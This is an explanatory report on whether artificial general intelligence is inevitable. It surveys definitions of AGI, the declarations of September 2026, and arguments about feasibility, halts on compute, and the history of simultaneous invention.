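# Whether the eventual development of artificial general intelligence is inevitable

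## What "AGI" and "inevitable" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Several AI companies say they aim to build it. Some writers think someone will eventually succeed whatever anyone decides, because computing keeps getting cheaper, many organisations could do the work, and the rewards are very large. Others think that control of the chip supply, regulation or an international agreement could postpone AGI indefinitely, and they point to other technologies that people have held back. The dispute is partly about facts, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what counts as AGI and what counts as inevitable.

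### Definitions of AGI

The best-known definition is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes a hiring test for it. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) lists these definitions alongside a cruder one from leaked documents, in which Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at $100 billion of profit.

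An economic definition of AGI can at least be checked against payrolls and accounts, but whether a system meets it depends on more than the system itself. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Under a strict reading of such a definition, a change in wages could make the same software qualify as AGI or stop qualifying.

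*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the tests psychologists use to measure general ability in people, and takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human cognition: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of a score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The paper calls its subject "human-level AI", as opposed to "economy-level AI", and its definition leaves out physical skill and specialist know-how. Most well-educated adults can't draft a patent, for example,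 so an AI could score 100% without being able to draft one.

Other definitions focus on learning. The researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at known tasks is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it with enough data and tuning. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills instead. The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests based on this idea. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this standard, an AI that did every job in the economy would still fall short if it had needed vastly more practice than a person to learn them. That may be the right way to judge its intelligence, but it is less useful for working out whether machines will one day do those jobs.

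The weakest definitions require only breadth. Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because existing language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

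### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for it.

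Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had trained it on, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). In the same announcement he promised 400,000 more chips (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*). Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, after the interviewer Lex Fridman offered him a definition of it as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. He added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026).

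Researchers were mostly unpersuaded. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society runs a conference and a journal on the subject, and its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also raises the question of whether AGI has to be a single system. Its example is the solution that OpenAI had just proposed to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.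 ARC Prize, on whose test Astra had just scored up to 99.9%, called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI.

The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accuses the sceptics of raising the standard for AGI. It notes that Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition but then switched to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence (AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks). The complaint has some force, because standards for AGI tend to rise as machines improve, but it doesn't support Huang, who named no standard.

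AGI already exists under a weak enough definition, so there is nothing left to prevent. But almost everyone who argues about inevitability is asking about machines that could do the thinking part of nearly every job, so the rest of this report uses the strong definition from the opening paragraph. Fletcher and Khan point out that "as capable as humans" might refer to the best person at a task, a random person or some average of everyone. Here it refers to the people who do the work in question, such as radiologists for scans and patent lawyers for patents. The definition covers cognitive work but not physical work such as plumbing, and a system that combines several models can qualify. None of the declarations of September 2026 came with evidence that Astra meets this standard.

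### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In its strongest sense, "AGI is inevitable" means that AGI will be developed whatever anyone chooses, just as the Sun will one day burn out. It is hard to see what could establish that. People would have to build AGI, using chips and electricity that other people supply, and nobody would build it if every laboratory and government chose to stop and never resumed. A catastrophe that ended industrial civilisation would also prevent it.

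A more modest claim is that AGI will come if research continues. An example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, the conjecture that humanity will obtain all important feasible capabilities unless development efforts effectively cease. This leaves open whether they will cease. Someone can accept the claim and still campaign for a ban. Most people who want a ban do accept something like it, since there is little point in forbidding what nobody could achieve.

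The claim that bears on policy is that no politically attainable action can prevent AGI. A worldwide stop might be conceivable and technically feasible, yet still be more than rival governments could agree on and enforce. It is hard to say what is attainable, because what politicians and companies will consider changes, sometimes quickly. The Next Web noted that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Such a call is far from an actual slowdown, but it would be rash to judge what is politically possible from attitudes in a single year. Beliefs about what is possible also affect the outcome, because officials who think a treaty is hopeless will not negotiate one. The claim therefore has to be about what people could achieve over some period if they tried, not only what they intend now.

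Arguments about whether AGI is inevitable tend to shift from one meaning of "inevitable" to another. For example, a writer might start with the history of technology, which at best supports the claim that research will continue, and end by telling legislators that a ban is futile. That conclusion needs evidence about politics and enforcement, which the history of invention does not provide.

The answer also depends on what is supposed to be inevitable. Fletcher and Khan warn against treating the current situation in AI as inevitable, and they trace today's products to particular decisions about business models, infrastructure and design. They may well be right about that even if AGI is unavoidable. Chatbots owned by a handful of American companies could be an accident of history, and AGI could still be developed by some other route.

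### Delay, postponement and prevention

A prediction that AGI will come "eventually" has no deadline, so no number of years without AGI can disprove it. That makes it important to know what a restriction on AGI development is meant to achieve.

A delay makes AGI arrive later than it otherwise would. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios, and in October it abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. These decisions held back products but don't show that development of the underlying technology slowed. Even a twenty-year delay in development itself, which might matter a great deal to the people living through it, would be compatible with the claim that AGI is inevitable eventually.

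Indefinite postponement means delaying AGI with no set end date. It would require a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, which would last as long as people maintained it. Permanent prevention is much harder, because AGI must then never arrive, even under later governments or after a treaty collapses. Nobody could observe that they had achieved it. Because of these differences, the two camps can end up arguing about different things, with one saying that no ban can last forever and the other saying that a ban could last as long as we want it to. If a halt held for two centuries and then failed, that would support the first claim, but the halt would not have been pointless.

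### Compute, models and methods

Any halt needs something that governments can see and count, and the usual candidate is compute. The word covers both the computing work of training or running an AI system and the hardware that does it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, not the number per second. For example, 100,000 chips each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second without pause for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for Astra, its first run on that scale, though it has not published the model's architecture or size.

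Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Running the model means computing an output from an input with those numbers fixed. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although a service with a billion users needs a great deal in total. The difference matters for any ban because a rule against large training runs would not stop people from running existing models.

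Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a result, everyone who knows the technique can do what previously took twice the hardware, without any shipment that customs could detect. Software around a finished model, which developers call scaffolding, can also make the model more capable without retraining. Scaffolding includes tools, memory and teams of model copies. Astra's best score on ARC Prize's test rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

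A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer can stop publishing new open-weight models but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

### The premises of the argument

In its usual form the argument that AGI is inevitable needs four premises.

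1. AGI is possible: people could build some machine that meets the definition.
2. It becomes affordable: costs fall, or budgets grow, until at least one company, state or group can pay for it.
3. Someone who can afford it will want to build it.
4. Nobody can stop them all.

The argument for inevitability fails if any one of these four premises is false. Suppose that each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which would make AGI a serious prospect but far from inevitable. These figures are only an illustration, and the real probabilities would change over time. As AGI gets cheaper, more parties can afford it, so it becomes more likely that at least one of them wants it and harder to stop them all. Enforcement has the opposite effect, because it makes secret attempts more expensive and less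 attractive.

The last three premises have to be true of the same party at the same time. That party must be willing to build AGI, able to pay for it, and out of reach of those who would stop it. A rich state that honours a ban does not build AGI, and neither does an enthusiast who would defy the ban but cannot buy the chips. If the future is long enough, though, only one such party has to succeed, so those enforcing a halt have to stop every attempt.

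## Whether human-level machine intelligence is possible

The first premise of the argument for inevitability is that people could build AGI. Most AI developers take this for granted, but some scientists and philosophers have tried to prove it false. Some of them argue that no computer could ever match human intelligence, even in principle. Others accept that a suitable program exists in principle but argue that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time. Either conclusion would rule out AGI in practice.

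### The argument from intractability

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. In computational complexity theory, a problem is tractable if the work of solving it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of 100 symbols, a method whose steps grow as the cube of the length takes a million steps, while a method whose steps double with every extra symbol takes about 10<sup>30</sup>. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so their argument concerns whether AGI is feasible rather than whether it is possible in principle.

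They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real laboratory offers. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones, and the data contain no errors or bias. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as the resulting program fits in the available memory.

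The standard for success is very low. A program A passes if, for a randomly drawn situation s,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B<sub>s</sub> contains the ones people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If people might show any of 10 behaviours out of a possible 1,000, guessing works 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). That margin may shrink as descriptions get longer, though no faster than one over a fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The learning method needs only a similarly small chance of producing a program that passes.

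The proof links this task to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. The solver gets random strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1, and is promised that either some small, fast program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which. This is hard even though the two cases are so far apart, because a small program can scramble its input so thoroughly that the labels look random to anyone who doesn't already know the program.

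If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met the low standard, it could be used to solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly. Dr. Ingenia would give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. That program would beat chance if a perfect predictor existed and not otherwise, which would settle the puzzle. Solving the puzzle quickly is impossible, so no such method exists. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption, roughly that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

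Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind. They also reject the idea of building abilities separately and then joining them. They argue that if both steps were tractable, the whole task would be too, which contradicts the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the argument would also rule out tasks that machine learning already performs. If "AGI" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs, every step of the mathematics stays the same, yet programs have classified those photographs successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell dark images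 from bright ones is intractable.

Guerzhoy traces the error to the data. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr. Ingenia's method might work on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's strings, in which case it would not solve the puzzle and the contradiction would disappear. The proof establishes that every feasible learning method fails on some distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and it has a great deal of structure. A record of human chess games, for example, contains almost only legal moves, so a learner can ignore nearly all the conceivable alternatives.

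One idea for filling the gap with a better proof is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption, so human behaviour must contain patterns as hard to learn as a good cipher. Guerzhoy points out that learning becomes easier if the data include the working on the paper. If they leave it out, the task is no longer a sensible test of intelligence, because people can't guess the output of a cipher with a secret key either. A successful proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for the assumptions built into real learning systems. For example, engineers got good results on photographs partly by designing networks that suited the structure of natural images.

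This reply seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI. The theorem's application to existing systems is also doubtful. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, often with many pages of earlier text as the "situation", whereas van Rooij and colleagues maintain that the AIs built in practice don't beat chance by even a small margin. AGI also doesn't have to behave like a person. A machine that read scans as accurately as a radiologist but made different mistakes would still do the job.

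The failure of the proof doesn't show that human-level ability is feasible to learn. It could still be infeasible for some reason that no one has yet identified, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

### The argument from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim that AGI is impossible regardless of the resources spent on it. Their argument, slightly simplified, is as follows.

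1. AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

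Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because human intelligence arises from a complex system, and such systems can't be modelled accurately enough to reproduce it. By a complex system they mean, among other things, one whose behaviour depends on a long history rather than its last step or two, and whose workings can't be averaged out in a model without losing information. Turbulence in a fluid is among the simplest examples. They accept that complex systems obey the laws of physics, but argue that any approximate model will diverge from the real system exponentially fast, and that fixing this would take a bigger advance in mathematics than the invention of calculus. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they think engineers will never match even the general cognitive performance of crows.

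In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) attacks the second step by distinguishing emulation from simulation. To emulate a system is to do what it does in the same way, while to simulate it is only to get the same results by whatever method. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing long multiplication, but nobody had to model the child's brain to build one. AGI only has to be functionally equivalent to human intelligence. It doesn't have to match a particular person, because human abilities cover a wide range and a machine could fall anywhere within it.

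Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and argue separately against other routes, partly because AGI would have to master language and, they say, no adequate mathematical model of conversation is possible. They conclude that machines will miss puns and give routine replies to urgent cries for help. Rapaport observes that people do these things too. Requiring a perfect model therefore holds machines to a higher standard than the humans they have to equal.

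The fourth step is no more secure. When mathematicians call something impossible, they usually have a proof, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith show that existing mathematics can't model complex systems perfectly, then cite eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, for the view that no future mathematics will. That is an appeal to authority, and an odd one, since the textbook on complex systems they rely on describes such systems as algorithmic.

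Even without new mathematics, a model can be wrong in detail and still be accurate enough for its purpose. Simon (2023), in a review of the book, notes that exact solutions are out of reach for most complex systems, even for three bodies moving under gravity, so scientists have to approximate. A weather simulation stops matching the actual weather after a few weeks because small errors grow, but it still produces realistic weather. Similarly, a machine that converses has to say something sensible, but it needn't predict exactly what a particular person would have said.

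### The brain as an existence proof

The main argument that AGI is possible starts from the human brain. Brains are physical objects that do all the cognitive work people do, so the laws of physics allow a physical object to do that work. Evolution produced brains without a designer or a mathematical model, which also counts against the idea that making an intelligent system first requires a complete theory of one.

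In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses the existence of human beings to argue against claims that achieving human-level language is intractable. If the Earth is a physical system and it produced creatures with human-level language, then a physical process has already solved the problem. Anyone who still calls it intractable has to say either that the standard assumptions of complexity theory are false or that human beings are the result of an astronomically unlikely accident. The second option isn't absurd, because only intelligent creatures can ask how intelligence arose, however rare it is in the universe. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that evolution readily produces intelligence.

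The fact that a physical object can have human-level intelligence doesn't prove that a computer can, and the physicist Roger Penrose has argued that computers can't. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks that human mathematicians can see the truth of such statements where a program following fixed rules can't, and he concludes that the brain must use some process beyond ordinary computation. The usual objection is that his argument requires mathematicians to be consistent and to know that they are, but real mathematicians make mistakes. Even if Penrose were right, engineers might learn to build devices that use the same process, though not with today's chips.

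The existence of brains also doesn't settle how much computing power engineers would need to develop human-level machine intelligence. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking doesn't have to use much energy once the right machinery exists. But evolution took more than 500 million years, and countless animals, to get from the first nervous systems to ours. If engineers had to repeat that search by computer, they could need more computing power than they could buy. They may need far less than a full repeat would take, because they can select for intelligence directly. Or they may need more, if human intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck.

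It also doesn't show which route engineers should take. They might copy the brain in detail, imitate evolution, or train systems that work quite differently. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is most plausible against detailed copying, but the leading AI companies are training language models instead.

### What machines could do by late 2026

Recent achievements can refute claims that no machine can do a certain kind of work, because a single machine that does it is enough to disprove the claim. A machine's failure at the work proves much less, because a later one may succeed.

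On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

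No one had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have found the proof in its training data. This is a serious problem for the view that machines can only rearrange what people have already written. The proof also shows that a computer can do very hard mathematics, though it doesn't refute Penrose, whose argument concerns what a fixed set of rules can never prove. It shows much less about generality, because mathematics suits machines unusually well, since a program such as Lean can check their work automatically, and because a mathematician guided the approach until near the end.

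The Remote Labor Index is a better test of breadth. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

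For about two projects in five, then, the work was at least as good as a professional's, and it hardly matters to a client whether a "decoy" produced it. The rise from 2.5% also suggests that the tasks machines failed in 2025 are a poor guide to what they can never do. But Fable still fell short on nearly three projects in five, and those may be harder in ways that further training won't fix. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish AGI, because freelance projects usually have a clear brief and a finished product that someone can inspect, whereas much cognitive work, such as running a department or looking after a client for ten years, has neither.

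AGI therefore looks very likely to be possible, though nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a machine with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that such a machine can exist.

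## The argument that feasible technologies always get invented

Even if AGI is possible, it doesn't follow that anyone will build it. Some writers argue that someone will, because people eventually invent everything that is both feasible and useful. If this general claim is true, no separate argument is needed for AGI, since it would plainly be useful.

### The technological completion conjecture

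Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful, conditional version of this claim. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that, unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices, so it applies whether the machines that eventually do human cognitive work are developed from language models or from detailed copies of the brain. It is also about the long run: Bostrom accepts that funding one field rather than another changes which capabilities come first, but he expects the neglected ones to come eventually. Researchers may find an indirect route to them, or general advances may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

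Because the conjecture is conditional, it can't show by itself that AGI is inevitable. Bostrom also describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though science in general continued.

A permanent ban on AGI would have to work in this last way. The "efforts" in Bostrom's condition are those of science and technology as a whole, which a ban on AI research alone wouldn't end. If the conjecture is true, AGI would be developed despite the ban. Anyone who thinks such a ban could last forever has to reject the conjecture, while someone who only wants to postpone AGI can accept it.

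Bostrom's reasoning fits neglected technologies better than banned ones. A tiny effort may be enough to develop a neglected technology, because nobody is trying to prevent it. People enforcing a ban would try to stop small efforts as well as large ones, though this would get harder as the effort needed to develop the technology shrank.

### Simultaneous invention

Bostrom offers a conjecture, so the evidence has to come from history. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the historical case and apply it to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can slow but not stop from running down into a valley.

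Inventions depend on earlier inventions, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Barnett and colleagues argue that once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, and often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues think GPT-4 also came soon after its prerequisites. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

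Sociologists have collected cases like these for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions don't depend on any single inventor and are inevitable if the preconditions are in place. Robert Merton, who called such cases "multiples", went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Merton's evidence included the scientist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Several people also reached the idea of multiples independently, and Merton's partial list of them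 includes Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

Later work on patents supports the same conclusion. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams had independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Many of the exceptions began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

All this is strong evidence against the idea that progress depends on a few irreplaceable geniuses. If Bell had never been born, people would still have had telephones, probably about as soon. But a halt to AI development would stop every developer at once, leaving no one to take the others' place.

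In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Attention depends on funding, careers and law, so a government can reduce it more easily than it can take away knowledge and tools that people already have.

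### The inventions nobody made

A list of multiple discoveries is poor evidence that everything discoverable gets discovered, because it can't include anything that nobody discovered.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up at random for one. Some apples attract several hands and others attract none. The number of hands per apple approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events. If the average number of finders is λ, the probability that exactly k people find a given thing is

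P(k) = λ<sup>k</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup>/k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). With one man per apple, λ is 1. The chance that nobody finds a given thing is then e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one person finds it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Price compared the model with Merton's collection of 264 multiples.

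| Independent finders | Expected among 1,000 findable things | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits Merton's counts well for discoveries with two, three and four finders. If it also holds for the rows that Merton couldn't fill, his 264 multiples are what one would expect if more than a third of findable things were never found. Simultaneous discovery can therefore be frequent even if many things are never discovered.

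Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked for rival inventors of about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly succeeded. The figure rises to 105 cases, or 55%, if it includes serious attempts that failed and earlier descriptions that could plausibly have worked, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor. In Price's model, 42% of discoveries have more than one discoverer, which is close to Potter's lower figure. Potter may have undercounted, since people tend to stop working on a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it.

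The model fails in the last row of the table, where it predicts only four discoveries with five or more finders and Merton found 17. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same pattern in four datasets, including Merton's and a database of protein structures. In each, a few discoveries had far more finders than a Poisson distribution predicts. One likely reason is that some problems attract many more people than others.

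Unequal attention increases the number of missed discoveries. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have an average of 0.1 finders each and the other half have 1.9. The overall average is still 1, but people now miss about 90% of the unpopular half and 15% of the popular half, or 53% overall. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their data can't establish this because it includes only breakthroughs that somebody made.

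Most individual research results have few potential discoverers. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often people independently make the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers submit nearly every protein model to a shared database, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. For American patents, the rate of simultaneous invention was about 0.02%.

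Clancy then asks how long an idea would stay undiscovered if its discoverer dropped it. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Important ideas are likely to be found sooner because more people look for them. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main advances in science and technology are robust to losing their discoverers, but smaller ones aren't. The discoveries most easily lost are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards.

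AGI clearly belongs to the trunk. Companies, governments and thousands of researchers already know it would be important, so lack of interest won't prevent its invention. If an average of five groups would independently succeed, the chance that none does is e<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.7%. AGI could still depend on an obscure idea that few people are looking for, but that is a weak reason to expect it never to come, because so many people are working on the problem and there is more than one possible route.

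The 0.7% figure depends on how many groups are free to try, and on each succeeding or failing independently of the others. A successful halt would have to reduce that number by acting on all the groups at once, so their outcomes would no longer be independent. The rate at which inventors duplicated one another when nobody was stopping them is very weak evidence about whether such a halt is feasible.

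### Isolated civilisations

Barnett and colleagues also compare civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish civilisation had evolved separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated agriculture, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies eventually find it.

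Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* with the example of the wheel. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built an almost perfectly straight paved road more than sixty miles long, but had no carts to drive along it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draft animals, but Drago notes that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and thinks the Incas' llamas could have pulled carts. He adds that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states. The Greeks had a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

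There have also been very few independent trials. Spain got writing and the number zero through contact with other parts of Europe, Asia and North Africa rather than inventing them itself, so the comparison with Mexico is between two large connected regions. Australia, whose people were isolated for much longer, had no metal smelting when Europeans arrived. Its small population and lack of plants suitable for farming may explain the difference, but if so, convergence depends on conditions that not every society meets.

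Wars and borders have sometimes separated researchers who started with the same knowledge, which allows a partial test of the argument. During the First World War, as Clancy describes, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before a Soviet colleague helped him. Clancy suspects that the most important results were more likely to be discovered on both sides, but nobody seems to have checked.

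Isolated societies therefore resemble each other less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. A defender could reply that wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico. Drago answers that this reply makes the theory unfalsifiable, since any missing technology might still arrive later. Drago adds that the Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so its people didn't develop it independently.

He is right about convergence, but the argument for inevitability doesn't depend on societies converging. Only one society has to build AGI, and the others can then copy it, buy it or live with the consequences. Differences between societies may make this more likely, since one society's rejection of a technology doesn't bind another that wants it. But civilisations now all know of one another, so a worldwide agreement could in principle cover everyone, which was impossible in 1519.

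### Competition between societies

A society that doesn't want a powerful technology may have to adopt it because its rivals have. The political scientist Allan Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). In his theory, economic and military competition pushes societies towards the technologies and forms of organisation that make them strong.

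The mechanism works like natural selection. Some societies adopt a technology that makes them richer or better at fighting, and the others then copy them or risk losing trade, territory or independence. Eventually nearly every surviving society has the technology, even if most would have preferred a world without it.

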